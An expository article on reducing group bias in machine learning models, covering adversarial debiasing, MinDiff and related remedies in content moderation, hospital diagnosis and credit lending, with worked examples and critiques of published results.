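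The original linear model flagged innocent items from one group of users, Group 1, 5.3 times as often as those from users outside the group. For Group 2, the ratio was 2.18. Beutel and colleagues do not identify the groups, and they removed the numbers from the axes of their graphs because the tests were sensitive. A ratio of 5.3 could mean 0.53% against 0.1%, or 26.5% against 5%, so readers cannot tell how many people the errors affected.

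They did not measure bias amplification either, but the model may well have amplified bias. It made more false positives on both groups and, as far as the limited data showed, missed fewer of their violations. Both differences raise a group's flagged rate relative to its true rate. If the raters found violations somewhat more often in these groups than elsewhere, the model probably exaggerated the difference. Nobody outside Google can check this without the violation rates.

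Several constraints ruled out the usual remedies. Only a small number of users had shared their demographics, so the team could use group membership in training and testing but not when classifying new items. It therefore could not set a separate threshold for each group. The team also had too little data to examine combinations of groups. The remedy had to be simple because engineers had to maintain the system.

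### Conditional equality

The team wanted equality of opportunity, meaning equal false positive rates, but found that the result depended heavily on which items they tested. Different groups posted for different purposes and audiences. Comparing groups can mislead even among items that did not violate the policy. In the case Beutel and colleagues plot, the protected group had more items close to the policy threshold, where the raters were unsure.

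Their metric, conditional equality, compares only items that share some feature A, such as a similar average rating. Write s = 1 for the group, s = 0 for other users, y for the average rating, ŷ for the prediction and τ for the threshold. The gap is

Σ pₐ × [P(ŷ ≥ τ | s = 1, y < τ, A = a) − P(ŷ ≥ τ | s = 0, y < τ, A = a)]

The sum runs over the values a of the feature, and the weights pₐ set how much each value counts. Here is an invented example with 1,000 innocent items from each side.

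| | Group | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly innocent items | 500 | 900 |
| Wrongly flagged | 5 (1%) | 9 (1%) |
| Borderline items | 500 | 100 |
| Wrongly flagged | 75 (15%) | 5 (5%) |
| Overall false positive rate | 8.0% | 1.4% |

The overall ratio is 5.7, but it depends on each group's mix of clear and borderline items, even when the model's error rate on each type stays the same. If other users had the group's mix, their overall rate would be 3%, and the ratio would fall to 2.7. If the group had the other users' mix instead, the ratio would be 1.7.

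Someone has to choose which feature to condition on. Conditioning on what people use the product for would allow higher error rates for some uses, which could hurt a group that favors those uses. Beutel and colleagues chose the average rating because it indicates how hard an item is to judge, and a model's mistake is more understandable when people disagree about the item.

That choice depends on their assumption that the raters are unbiased. If raters were too suspicious of a group's way of writing, they would rate that group's innocent items as borderline, and the metric would discount some of the resulting errors. The adjustment also doesn't help the users, who still lose innocent items at the higher overall rate.

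### What the adversary achieved

The team replaced the linear model with a neural network that had one hidden layer. They then added an adversary, trained to predict membership in Group 1 from that layer. They trained the adversary only on items within the policy, so the method targeted the false positive rate. The table shows each group's false positive rate divided by that of other users.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
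|---|---|---|
| Linear model, unadjusted | 5.3 | 2.18 |
| Linear model, in the later comparison | 2.62 | 1.76 |
| Neural network | 1.44 | 1.25 or 1.37 |
| Network with adversary for Group 1 | 1.04 | not reported |
| Network with correlation penalty for Group 1 | 1.05 | 1.31 |
| Network with correlation penalties for both groups | not reported | 1.11 |

Beutel and colleagues do not explain why the linear model's ratios are lower in the second row. Those ratios are most likely lower because they are the conditional versions. Beutel and colleagues also give two different figures for the plain network on Group 2.

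The adversary nearly eliminated the gap for Group 1, and the group's own false positive rate fell too, which the training did not explicitly require. But about three quarters of the fall from 2.62 to 1.04 came from replacing the linear model with a bigger one, before the adversary was added. The bigger model also lowered the ratio between Group 2's false positive rate and that of other users, but it raised the rate for both. The published results don't show how many real violations each version missed.

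Despite the good result, the team looked for an alternative because adversarial training was "sometimes unstable and difficult to reliably train well". The published ratios are averages over ten training runs, and the team does not report how many runs, if any, failed. Adversarial training was similarly unreliable in the benchmark comparisons.

### Penalizing correlation instead

The replacement, absolute correlation regularization, needs no second network. It adds to the predictor's loss the correlation between its scores f(x) and group membership s, measured on innocent items only:

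L_P + λ |Corr(f(x), s)|

With two groups, the correlation works out as

Corr = (m₁ − m₀) × √[q(1 − q)] / σ

where m₁ and m₀ are the average scores of the group and of other users, q is the group's share of the items, and σ is the standard deviation of all the scores. Suppose two innocent items from the group score 0.3 and 0.5, and two from other users score 0.1 and 0.3. The averages differ by 0.2, q is 0.5 and σ is 0.14, so the correlation is about 0.7. Dividing by σ stops the model from lowering the penalty just by squeezing all its scores closer together.

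This penalty did about as well as the adversary on Group 1, with a ratio of 1.05 against 1.04, and training was more stable. It barely helped Group 2, whose ratio fell only from 1.37 to 1.31. Adding a second penalty for Group 2 brought that ratio down to 1.11, but Group 2's own false positive rate did not fall. The gap must therefore have narrowed because the rate for other users rose, by roughly 13% to 23%, depending on which starting ratio is right.

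### MinDiff

Later that year, *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching* (Prost, Qian and colleagues, 2019) named this family of penalties MinDiff and proposed a stronger version. The correlation penalty has the same weakness as the direct penalty described earlier, because zero correlation requires only equal averages.

The new penalty, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares whole distributions. It uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two scores are:

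k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)² / l²)

Identical scores have a similarity of 1, and scores much further apart than the length l have a similarity near 0. The penalty is then

MMD = average k within A − 2 × average k between A and B + average k within B

If both groups have the same distribution of scores, the terms cancel and the penalty is zero. In the earlier example, everyone in group A scored 0.45 and group B was split evenly between 0.9 and 0, so the correlation was zero. But with l = 0.1, the average similarity is 1 within A, 0.5 within B because half of all pairs in B match, and almost 0 between the groups. The penalty is 1.5, so training would push the distributions together.

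Prost and colleagues tested both penalties on the Adult census data, averaging 20 runs for each setting. The correlation penalty could not bring the gap in false positive rates below 2 percentage points. MMD got it below 1 point with accuracy still above 83%. Zhang and colleagues' adversary had done about as well on these data, though in a single run and from a smaller starting gap. The argument for MMD over an adversary is therefore that MMD is easier to train, but Prost and colleagues did not run an adversary for comparison.

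They also applied MMD to two Google systems, again unnamed. On a classifier that flags undesirable items, the protected group's false positive rate was 5.22 times the majority's with the correlation penalty and 2.82 times with MMD. The team held the share of violations caught fixed, so the improvement did not come from catching fewer. A ratio of 2.82 is still a large disparity. The correlation penalty almost closed the gap in the first study but left a fivefold one here, so a remedy's success on one product is evidently weak evidence that it will work on another.

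The other system recommends items to users. The team looked at pairs of items in which the user clicked only one, and measured how often the model ranked the clicked item higher. The correlation penalty cut the gap between groups in this accuracy by 60%, and MMD cut the remaining gap by 65%, for a total reduction of 86%. In live tests, the team found no effect on the system's overall performance.

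Google made MinDiff public in November 2020. In the announcement, *Mitigating Unfair Bias in ML Models with the MinDiff Framework*, Prost and Beutel (2020) were blunter about the adversary than the first paper had been. They wrote that it "too frequently caused models to degenerate during training", which slowed product teams and made new teams wary of trying it. They also wrote that Google had launched improvements in several classifiers that moderate content quality, but they didn't name any. There is no other public evidence of where Google used the method.

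### Scarce group labels and the cost of upkeep

MinDiff is easier to train than an adversary, but it also needs group labels. *Applying MinDiff to Improve Model Fairness* (Misherghi and Greenspan, 2020), a tutorial on detecting toxic comments, reports good past results with at least 5,000 examples in each of the two sets that MinDiff's penalty compares. Misherghi and Greenspan used it to compare innocent comments that mention Jews or Muslims with comments that mention Christians. The largest gap in false positive rates fell from 2.4 points to 0.6. They left out other religious groups that had too few examples, so the smallest groups got no help. The penalty weight also needs tuning for each product.

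The results with fewer labels are discouraging. In *FRAPPÉ*, Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2023) trained a model with MinDiff, using group labels for only part of the Adult data. The model overfitted the fairness penalty, satisfying it on the few labeled people without becoming fair to others. Stopping training early prevented this but made the income predictions worse. With very few labels, MinDiff struggled to beat a crude baseline that takes an ordinary model and gives a random share of people the favorable outcome.

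Their solution leaves the original model alone and trains a small correction T to its scores:

corrected score = f(x) + T(x)

The correction minimizes the change in the model's predictions plus λ times the fairness penalty. Measuring the change requires neither true outcomes nor group labels, so it can use all the data, and only the penalty relies on the few labeled people. Begley and colleagues' adversarial correction used the same idea. For linear and logistic regression, Ţifrea and colleagues prove that the correction gives the same result as retraining the whole model with the penalty. In their tests with scarce labels, it was about as fair as MinDiff and more accurate.

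The correction also takes less time to maintain. Computing the full range of trade-offs between fairness and accuracy on the Adult data took 85.4 minutes with MinDiff and 11.7 with the correction. If a company changes its fairness criterion or adds a protected attribute, it retrains only the correction.

The public MinDiff library is no longer maintained. Its last release, 0.1.7.1, dates from May 2022, according to piwheels' *tensorflow-model-remediation*. Ecosyste.ms' *TensorFlow Model Remediation* lists the code as archived, with the last change in March 2023. A company that adopted it now would have to maintain the code itself. Google may still use its own version internally, and its researchers continued to work on the method.

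In *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* (2024), Google researchers asked PaLM 2, a large language model, whether comments were toxic. It wrongly flagged innocent comments about Muslims 1.89 times as often as those about Christians, and innocent comments about Jews 1.48 times as often. Asking the model in the prompt to be fair did not solve the problem. MinDiff requires training, so a company cannot use it on a model it only prompts. A FRAPPÉ correction needs only the model's scores and could narrow the gap. When the researchers trained a classifier on the language model's internal features, MinDiff generally gave the best trade-off.

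Another Google team reduced bias without using an adversary or retraining large models. Sturman, Joshi and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble*, trained a small model, with roughly a thousand parameters, on the outputs of three existing safety classifiers. They made copies of each training text that mentioned different identities, then gave more weight to the identities on which a first version of the model did worst. Across copies that differed only in the identity mentioned, the variance of the scores fell by 66.2% for hate and 61.9% for violence. The hate score for a harmless request for advice for someone coming out as gay fell from 0.50 to 0.02. On the original test set, a standard measure of performance fell by 1.8% for hate and 0.1% for violence.

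These text experiments avoid the shortage of demographic data because they only need to know which group a comment mentions, which anyone can see from the text. They don't identify the group its author belongs to. The 2019 classifier treated users from certain groups worse regardless of what they posted about, and rewriting identity terms would not detect that.

### Facebook's case against equal error rates

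Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness On The Ground*, explain why their team at Facebook did not adopt equal error rates as its default. They start from the costs of mistakes. If missing a violation is c times as bad as removing an innocent post, total harm is lowest when the system removes every post whose probability of breaking the rules is above

1 / (1 + c)

If removing an innocent post is ten times as bad as missing a violation, c is 0.1 and the threshold is 91%. The formula does not include how often a group breaks the rules, so the same threshold is best for every group unless mistakes harm some groups more. Equalizing error rates usually means setting a more lenient threshold for the group that posts more harassment, which amounts to treating harassment from that group as less harmful.

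Error rates also depend on posts that nobody would remove. If a group posts "Happy birthday!" more often, its false positive rate falls, even though the system treats its borderline posts no better. Harassers could exploit a similar effect if a platform equalized the share of violations it misses across groups. By flooding the platform with blatant abuse that is easy to catch, they would lower their group's miss rate, and the platform would have to let more of their subtler abuse through to restore equality.

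Conditional equality deals with some of this by comparing items of similar difficulty. Facebook's measure is the estimated share of posts near the cut-off that break the rules. If the share is 60% for one group and 90% for another, the system is removing the first group's posts on weaker grounds. Bakalar and colleagues also check the human labels by comparing ordinary labelers' decisions with those of experts and estimating whether labelers are stricter with some groups. Google's team had assumed that its raters were unbiased.

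They consider it "often unwise" to build fairness into training, because this makes the model less accurate and can hide the real fault, such as missing data or a badly chosen target. The Google results support part of this argument, since a better model lowered Group 1's false positive rate more than the adversary did. But the adversary then lowered that rate further, so it did more than hide a fault.

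Measuring the problem requires group labels even if no remedy uses them. Facebook rarely had data on race, religion or sexual orientation, and Bakalar and colleagues acknowledge that for some groups they could not do the analysis. (In lending, the law can also restrict collection.)

### What developers use

Most companies do not publish what they do about bias, but public code gives some indication. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (Das, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) examined 204 GitHub projects that use fairness toolkits. Most were for learning or general experiments, and 60 addressed a specific problem such as credit approval or predicting disease. Among the projects that tried to reduce bias, 13.8% used the category of methods that includes adversarial debiasing, compared with 20.7% that resampled or reweighted the data and 20.7% that trained under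 explicit fairness constraints.

Das and colleagues excluded such projects with only one contributor, and public code may not resemble companies' private code. They also read 4,212 issue reports and comments from the toolkits' pages. Developers struggled with installation and bugs, asked which method to use, and were often unsure what fairness should mean for their application or how to check whether a fix had worked.

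## Diagnosis in hospitals: whether the gains survive a change of site

Hospitals often adopt diagnostic models trained on other hospitals' patients. Disease rates, scanners and record-keeping differ between sites, and performance can suffer. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2025 review, reports losses of up to 24% in specificity, the share of healthy patients a model correctly clears, at outside hospitals. A fairness constraint fitted at one hospital must also hold at the new one. Two large studies, one using blood tests and the other X-rays, tested whether adversarial debiasing still works after such a move. Both measured gaps in error rates rather than bias amplification. The two are connected, because a model that satisfies equalized odds at a new site cannot widen the gap between groups there.

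### COVID-19 screening in four NHS trusts

Jenny Yang, Soltan and colleagues (2023), in *An adversarial training framework for mitigating algorithmic biases in clinical machine learning*, trained a small neural network to predict which patients arriving at UK emergency departments had COVID-19. It used vital signs and routine blood tests, and the aim was to rule out infection quickly. (Others had tried adversarial training in medicine before. The 2022 review *Algorithmic fairness in computational medicine* describes a model by Pfohl and colleagues for predicting heart disease, and *Addressing fairness in artificial intelligence for medical imaging* mentions one that reduced bias in classifying skin lesions.)

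The training data came from Oxford's hospitals. They included 114,957 visits from before the pandemic, which could not have involved COVID-19, and 701 confirmed cases from the first wave. Only 25 of the confirmed cases were in Black patients and 22 in South Asian patients.

The adversary was trained to predict ethnicity from the predicted probability and the patient's true infection status, as in Zhang and colleagues' design for equalized odds. Because there were more than two ethnic groups, the team measured fairness by the standard deviation of the groups' true positive rates and that of their false positive rates. Both would be zero under equalized odds.

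They also added a term to the predictor's loss:

L_P + L_P / L_A − λ L_A

Differentiating this shows what the new term does. Each training step now follows

(1 + 1/L_A) × (gradient of L_P) − (λ + L_P/L_A²) × (gradient of L_A)

When the adversary predicts ethnicity accurately, L_A is small and the second bracket is large. With L_P at 0.6 and L_A at 0.3, the new term adds 6.7 to the penalty weight. Once L_P has fallen to 0.3 and L_A has risen to 1.5, it adds only 0.13. The penalty for revealing ethnicity is therefore weighted most heavily while ethnicity is easy to detect. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, increased the penalty weight during training on the census data.

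The team chose a threshold meant to catch 90% of infections, then tested the model on later Oxford patients and on patients from three other NHS trusts. Spreads are in percentage points.

| | Patients (infected) | True positive spread, plain | True positive spread, debiased | False positive spread, plain | False positive spread, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, second wave | 22,857 (2,012) | 3.87 | 2.24 | 5.74 | 5.39 |
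| Portsmouth | 37,896 (2,005) | 4.90 | 4.80 | 3.61 | 3.61 |
| Birmingham | 10,293 (439) | 9.85 | 9.75 | 5.10 | 3.87 |
| Bedfordshire | 1,177 (144) | 9.64 | 9.54 | 10.39 | 9.70 |

Debiasing had little effect on overall performance. Both models caught between 84% and 87% of infections at every trust, somewhat below the target, and AUC changed by at most 0.01. But the benefit was mostly limited to Oxford, where the spread in true positive rates fell by 42%. It fell by only a tenth of a point at each of the other trusts. At Birmingham, however, the spread in false positive rates fell by about a quarter.

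Even the change of a tenth of a point at Portsmouth may not be real. When the published spreads are written as proportions and squared, they all come very close to numbers with four decimal places, so the team probably rounded the variances before taking square roots. If so, the Portsmouth change is the smallest the figures could show. Some groups were also very small. Bedfordshire's test data included 36 Black patients, of whom about four would have been infected at that trust's overall rate, so missing one more of them would lower the group's true positive rate by 25 points. The spreads were published without confidence intervals.

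In a second experiment, the adversary was trained to predict which trust a patient had attended. The team pooled the records of all four trusts and held back a fifth for testing. The spread between trusts fell from 2.00 to 1.73 points for true positives and from 5.29 to 4.80 for false positives, and the share of infections caught hardly changed (87.6% before, 87.8% after). Every trust in the test had also contributed training data, so this result is weak evidence of how the method would perform at a trust that had not.

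### Chest X-rays from six collections

A different team, Yuzhe Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), examined the question on a much larger scale in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 networks on 357,167 chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on five other collections, from California, Maryland (two), Spain and Vietnam. Each network predicted only one label, which was either one of three conditions (fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart) or "no finding", meaning that the X-ray showed nothing wrong.

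The fairness gap was the difference between two groups in how often the network missed an illness, measured by the false negative rate for the three conditions and the false positive rate for "no finding". The team compared patients over 80 with those under 40, Black patients with White patients, women with men, and Black women with White men.

They measured leakage, or how much demographic information a network encoded, by freezing its internal features and training a linear attacker, a logistic regression, to predict the group from them. Networks with more leakage tended to have wider fairness gaps, with correlations from 0.59 to 0.82 in the five combinations of task and attribute that they highlight. A network can encode the group without using it, so the correlations do not prove that leakage caused the gaps.

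The comparison covered six training methods, two of them adversarial. DANN is Ganin and colleagues' domain-adversarial network with demographic groups in place of domains, and CDANN is a version that also takes the diagnosis into account. The other four were ordinary training, two methods that give more weight to neglected groups, and one that averages a network's weights over the course of training.

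Debiasing worked on new patients from Boston. The rate at which ordinary networks missed an enlarged heart differed by about 20 percentage points between the oldest and youngest patients. DANN could close this gap while keeping a similar AUC, and so could Group DRO, one of the two methods that give more weight to neglected groups.

Among networks predicting "no finding", those with smaller gaps in error rates between groups had larger gaps in calibration, with correlations from −0.45 to −0.85. A model is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the patients it rates at 30% risk are ill. A doctor using one of the fairer networks might therefore have to interpret the same score differently for patients from different groups.

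Networks that were accurate in Boston were usually accurate elsewhere too, but fairness was much less predictable. In five of the 16 combinations of task and attribute tested, networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair at the other sites, and in three more the link was positive but weak. The correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was 0.98 for detecting fluid around the lungs when fairness was measured across age groups, and −0.50 for detecting collapsed lungs when it was measured across combinations of sex and race.

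Despite this, DANN had the lowest average gap of the six methods at new sites, across 42 combinations of collection, task and attribute. Among sufficiently accurate networks, picking the one with the least leakage on Boston data also worked better than picking the one with the smallest fairness gap there. The p-values for these two comparisons are below 10⁻⁹⁰, which overstates the certainty. A rank test on 42 results cannot produce a p-value that small, so the test must have used the 1,000 random resamples of those results. Only the Boston and California collections record race, so the evidence on race at a new site comes from a single place.

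A network can close a gap by offsetting one group difference with another, as Begley and colleagues' adversarial correction did on the census data. An offset learned at one hospital may be too large or too small at another. One plausible reason low leakage helps is that a network that cannot detect the group cannot apply such an offset. But leakage predicted error gaps poorly in Han and colleagues' experiments on tweets, so the benefit of low leakage may not extend beyond medical images.

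### Why a new site can undo the constraint

Suppose that, in every patient group, a model catches 90% of advanced cases of a disease and 50% of early cases, and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. At the first hospital, groups A and B each have 100 advanced and 100 early cases per 1,000 patients, so the model satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds. At a second hospital, group A has the same case rates, but the disease is twice as common in group B. The extra cases could be split evenly between advanced and early, as before, or they could all be early.

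| Per 1,000 patients | Both groups, first hospital | Group B, second hospital, same mix | Group B, second hospital, extra cases all early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| Ill and flagged | 140 | 280 | 240 |
| Healthy and flagged | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| True positive rate | 70% | 70% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Share flagged | 22% | 34% | 30% |
| Flags that are correct | 64% | 82% | 80% |

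The model is the same in every column. When the mix of stages stays the same, only the prevalence changes. The error rates stay equal, so equalized odds still holds, but demographic parity fails because the model flags 34% of group B and 22% of group A. If the extra cases are all early-stage, equalized odds fails too, with a 10-point gap in true positive rates.

Neither change makes the model amplify bias, because the true gap between the groups is 20 points and the predicted gap is only 12 or 8. In the same-mix case, the model would amplify bias if, for example, most of group B went to a clinic whose older scanner raised their false positive rate to 30%. The model would then flag 46% of group B, and the predicted gap would be 24 points.

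Yuzhe Yang and colleagues break down the gap at a new site as follows:

gap at new site = gap at home + change in group 1's error rate − change in group 2's error rate

A debiasing method fitted at one site controls only the gap between groups at that site. In one case, a network trained on the California X-rays to predict "no finding" had almost the same false positive rate for women and men there (a gap of −0.1 points). A false positive here means that the network missed an illness. In Boston, that rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

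Differences in prevalence explain only part of the gaps in real data. When the team rebalanced the Boston test set so that every combination of age and race had the same disease rate, some gaps shrank but significant ones remained.

A decision threshold chosen at one hospital can also perform differently at another. With a threshold chosen on Oxford data, the COVID-19 model's specificity ranged from about 63% in Portsmouth to 82% in Bedfordshire. Jenny Yang and colleagues suggest setting the threshold separately at each site, which would require local test results. Checking fairness would also require enough patients from each group. According to Yuzhe Yang and colleagues, as of 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration did not require validation at outside sites and relied on the developer's own assessment. They argue for continued monitoring of each group's results after a hospital starts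 using a model.

### Benchmarks of medical imaging

The broadest comparison is less favorable to debiasing. In *MEDFAIR*, Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) trained more than 7,000 models on ten collections of medical images, ranging from 110 brain scans to 370,955 chest X-rays. They compared ordinary training with ten alternatives, three of them adversarial (LAFTR, CFair and Learning Not to Learn). No method was significantly better than ordinary training on overall AUC, on the AUC of the worst-off group or on the gap in AUC between groups. The same was true when they tested the models at a new site. Some methods that had ranked above ordinary training at the original site ranked below it at the new one.

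This seems to contradict the X-ray study, in which DANN closed large gaps on data from the site where it was trained. The choice of measure may explain much of the difference. A group's AUC depends only on how well a model ranks patients within that group. If a model gives every older patient a score 0.2 too high, its AUC for older patients stays the same, but its false positive rate for them at a fixed threshold rises. An adversary that removed this offset would improve equalized odds without changing any group's AUC or the gaps between groups. Overall AUC could still change, because it also compares patients from different groups. MEDFAIR's significance test also requires consistent gains across many datasets, some with only a few hundred images, so it could miss a method that helps on certain tasks.

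Changing how the final model is selected is simpler, and it did help. Developers train many versions of a model with different settings and usually keep the one with the best overall performance. Zong and colleagues instead considered only versions that no other version could beat for one group without doing worse for another. From these, they kept the one with the best result for its worst-off group. With ordinary training, this significantly improved the worst-off group's AUC without significantly reducing overall AUC. The method requires group labels in the validation data but no adversary.

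SWAD, which ranked highest for both overall and worst-group AUC, also has no adversary. It averages a network's weights during training to make the network less sensitive to changes in the data, and it does not use group labels. Zong and colleagues suspect that it did well because medical datasets contain several sources of bias at once, such as wrong labels and underrepresented groups, while most debiasing methods target one. SWAD sometimes widened the gap between groups even when it improved results for every group.

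*FairMedFM* (2024) extends this kind of testing to foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. It covers 20 models and 17 datasets, and says work on reducing their bias is still at an early stage.

### Equality by making a group worse off

A gap can close because the worse-served group gains or because the better-served group loses, which philosophers call levelling down. On the census data, the gap in false negatives closed because the model missed more high-earning men. A diagnostic model that closed the gap in the same way would miss more cancers in the better-served group.

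*Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) found that several remedies harmed both men and women when networks were used to recognize 13 attributes, such as smiling, in photographs of celebrities. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the attributes. The first three rows are for one network that recognizes all the attributes, and the last three are for a separate network for each attribute.

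| | Accuracy, worse-served group | True positive rate, better-served group | True positive rate, worse-served group | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.5% | 72.3% | 57.1% | 15.2 |
| Adversary | 88.1% | 59.6% | 40.7% | 18.9 |
| Separate classifiers for men and women | 88.9% | 75.6% | 66.1% | 9.6 |
| Ordinary training | 90.1% | 73.9% | 61.3% | 12.5 |
| Direct penalty on the gap | 87.9% | 56.1% | 52.3% | 3.8 |
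| Added synthetic pictures | 90.4% | 74.1% | 59.8% | 14.3 |

The direct penalty nearly closed the gap in true positive rates by lowering one group's rate by 18 points and the other's by 9. The adversary lowered both rates and widened the gap. Adding synthetic images, chosen to help whichever group was doing worse, was the only approach here that raised that group's accuracy, but the gap also grew.

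Zietlow and colleagues attribute this to the size of the networks. A large network can learn to classify every training picture correctly. It then makes no errors on either group, so equalized odds already holds on those pictures and a penalty calculated on them has nothing to correct. The gap on new pictures comes from how well the network generalizes to each group, which the penalty doesn't measure. Anything that makes the network less accurate can still narrow the gap, since a classifier that guesses at random satisfies equalized odds. Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging models by their accuracy on the group they classify least accurately, and collecting more data on that group.

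Smaller models level down for a different reason, which Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) set out in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. Requiring equality between groups does not fix the level at which they should be equal, so developers choose the most accurate model that meets the requirement. Suppose a cancer-screening model catches 80% of future cases among White patients and 60% among Black patients. Raising the lower rate means flagging more Black patients, starting with those the model is least certain about. Each further step changes a more confident prediction and loses more accuracy. If the loss grows with the square of the change in a group's rate, moving one group by 20 points loses 400 units, while moving each group by 10 loses 200 in total. The most accurate solution is therefore to set both rates at 70%, although missing more cancers in White patients does not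 help Black patients.

Someone who values equality for its own sake can accept levelling down despite this objection, but few philosophers value equality alone. A stronger reply concerns scarce goods. If a model decides who gets one of a few intensive-care beds, favouring one group harms another, and Zong and colleagues consider equality between groups a suitable aim there. This reply doesn't apply to cancer detection, because detecting one patient's cancer doesn't use up the ability to detect another's. Levelling down can also put pressure on people to fix an inequality. Benton County in Oregon suspended all marriage licenses during the dispute over same-sex marriage, and a developer could similarly withhold an accurate model until it worked for everyone. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that such reasons can justify levelling down, but say developers rarely give any.

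In the X-ray results, DANN and Group DRO reduced gaps in Boston without a notable loss in AUC, even for the worst-off group, so levelling down is not inevitable in medical imaging. It is impossible to judge from the spreads whether it happened in the COVID-19 study, because they would shrink in the same way if minority patients' infections became easier to detect or if White patients' became harder to detect.

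Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality with a minimum rate for every group, for example that the model must catch at least 75% of cancers in each. Lowering the rate for White patients would then achieve nothing. When they set such a minimum for positive predictions on the Adult data, women's rate rose until it matched men's, and only then did both rise together. Zong and colleagues favor a similar rule for diagnosis, choosing the model h that gives the best result to its worst-off group:

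maximize over h: the smallest U_s(h) among all groups s

Here U_s(h) is the model's performance for group s. Under this rule, AUCs of 0.90 and 0.80 are better than 0.79 and 0.78, although the second pair is more equal.

Requiring a minimum detection rate for every group usually reduces overall accuracy more than setting the groups' rates equal at a level between them. In screening, this means more healthy people are called in for unnecessary scans. A health service with a fixed number of scans may also be unable to raise one group's detection rate without lowering another's. Screening is then scarce, like intensive-care beds, and the case for equal rates is stronger.

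## Credit decisions: commercial use and the law on protected attributes

Google replaced its adversary because it was hard to train, but two American lending companies, Zest AI and Upstart, advertise their use of adversarial debiasing. Zest AI builds credit models for lenders, and Upstart runs a platform through which banks and investors make consumer loans. Both use the method to find what US lawyers call a less discriminatory alternative, a model that still meets the lender's needs but has smaller gaps between groups. The method requires group labels, but the law bars most US lenders from asking applicants their race.

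### What Zest AI and Upstart sell

Zest AI, formerly ZestFinance, describes its method in a patent document, *Systems and methods for model fairness*, which goes back to a filing in March 2019. The method uses the usual design, in which an adversary tries to predict a protected attribute from the credit model's score. Training with several penalty weights produces a series of models that the lender can compare on accuracy, fairness and projected profit.

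An adversary that receives only the score enforces demographic parity, so it pushes the groups' scores together even if their repayment rates differ. This suits a common test in lending, the adverse impact ratio (AIR):

AIR = approval rate of the protected group / approval rate of the comparison group

Some credit models combine decision trees, which have no gradients for an adversary to use. ZestFinance's solution is to train a neural network to copy the tree model's scores, debias the copy, and then blend the two:

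blended score = w × F(x) + (1 − w) × E(x)

Here E is the original model, F is the debiased copy, and w is between 0 and 1. If two groups' average scores differ by 10 points under E and 2 under F, setting w to 0.5 gives a difference of 6 points.

The patent document allows a separate adversary for each protected attribute, or a single one that predicts whether a person belongs to any protected group. The single adversary is simpler, but the model could keep it from predicting membership by raising one protected group's scores and lowering another's.

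The performance figures come from Zest AI, which sells the technology. In testimony to Congress, the company said its technology would have predicted defaults on consumer loans 34% more accurately in the Great Recession (Zest AI, 2024). That figure is for its credit models in general and does not measure what the adversary adds.

Upstart first tried removing variables, which made its model less accurate but not much fairer. It then tried searching over model settings, which was slow and helped only slightly. According to Upstart's *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing*, the company now trains its main model for accuracy alone, freezes it, and uses an adversary to train a separate adjustment to the predictions. Begley and colleagues' correction for the census model had the same design. Upstart reports "significant fairness improvements and minimal accuracy loss" but gives no numbers.

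Upstart also assumes that predictions are unbiased if the adversary cannot detect a protected attribute. The experiments on tweets showed that when a representation has 300 numbers, the adversary's failure is weak evidence that the attribute has been removed. A credit score is a single number, so a lender can check the result directly by comparing groups' scores and approval rates, though this check depends on accurate group labels.

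### An independent test

The best outside evidence comes from FinRegLab, a nonprofit research group, and researchers at Stanford. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) gave seven companies, including Zest AI, the same credit models and asked for less discriminatory alternatives. Five responded, but the published results do not show which company produced which alternative.

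The data, split between training and testing, covered about 650,000 people who applied for a credit card in 2011 and 2012. The models predicted serious delinquency, bankruptcy or a written-off card debt within two years. One was a logistic regression with 44 features. Another used 652 features and XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. The researchers estimated race from names and locations, and compared Black and Hispanic applicants with non-Hispanic White applicants.

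The companies and researchers tried three kinds of remedy:

- **Dropping features.** Two companies recommended removing the features that contributed most to the gap. On XGBoost, the better of these reduced the gap at a high cost in accuracy, and the worse one only reduced accuracy.
- **Reweighting.** One company changed the weights of the training examples, which had almost no effect. It used only four distinct weights, so this was a weak test of the method.
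- **Automated search.** One method added a direct penalty on the gap, one combined such a penalty with an adversary, and one searched over features and settings without using race to build the models.

Only the automated methods consistently found good trade-offs. The table shows the fairest XGBoost model from each, assuming the lender approves everyone with a predicted default risk below 20%. The approval rates are approximate, and the gaps and ratios are calculated from them.

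| | Black and Hispanic applicants approved | White applicants approved | Gap | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting models | 56% | 78% | 22 points | 0.72 |
| Automated method 1 | 66% | 80% | 14 points | 0.83 |
| Automated method 2 | 67% | 78% | 11 points | 0.86 |
| Automated method 3 | 76% | 86% | 10 points | 0.88 |

Automated search typically raised the AIR by about 0.10 and lowered AUC by about 2.5 points. It also led to more bad loans. Among minority applicants, the rate of approvals that ended in default rose by 7, 8 and 16 points. Method 3 approved more people in both groups, so part of its improvement may come from more lenient lending in general. (The study also reports that method 3 cut wrongful rejections of minority applicants by 23 points. That cannot be right, because the starting rate was about 20%.)

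Blattner and colleagues did not measure bias amplification, but there are signs of it in their figures. Default rates in the two groups differed by about 10 percentage points, while the starting models' rejection rates differed by 22. The comparison is rough, because a lender that rejects everyone above 20% risk turns away many people who would repay, and nobody knows whether the rejected applicants would have defaulted. Still, race was more strongly associated with rejection than with recorded default, and the fairest alternative models removed most or all of that excess.

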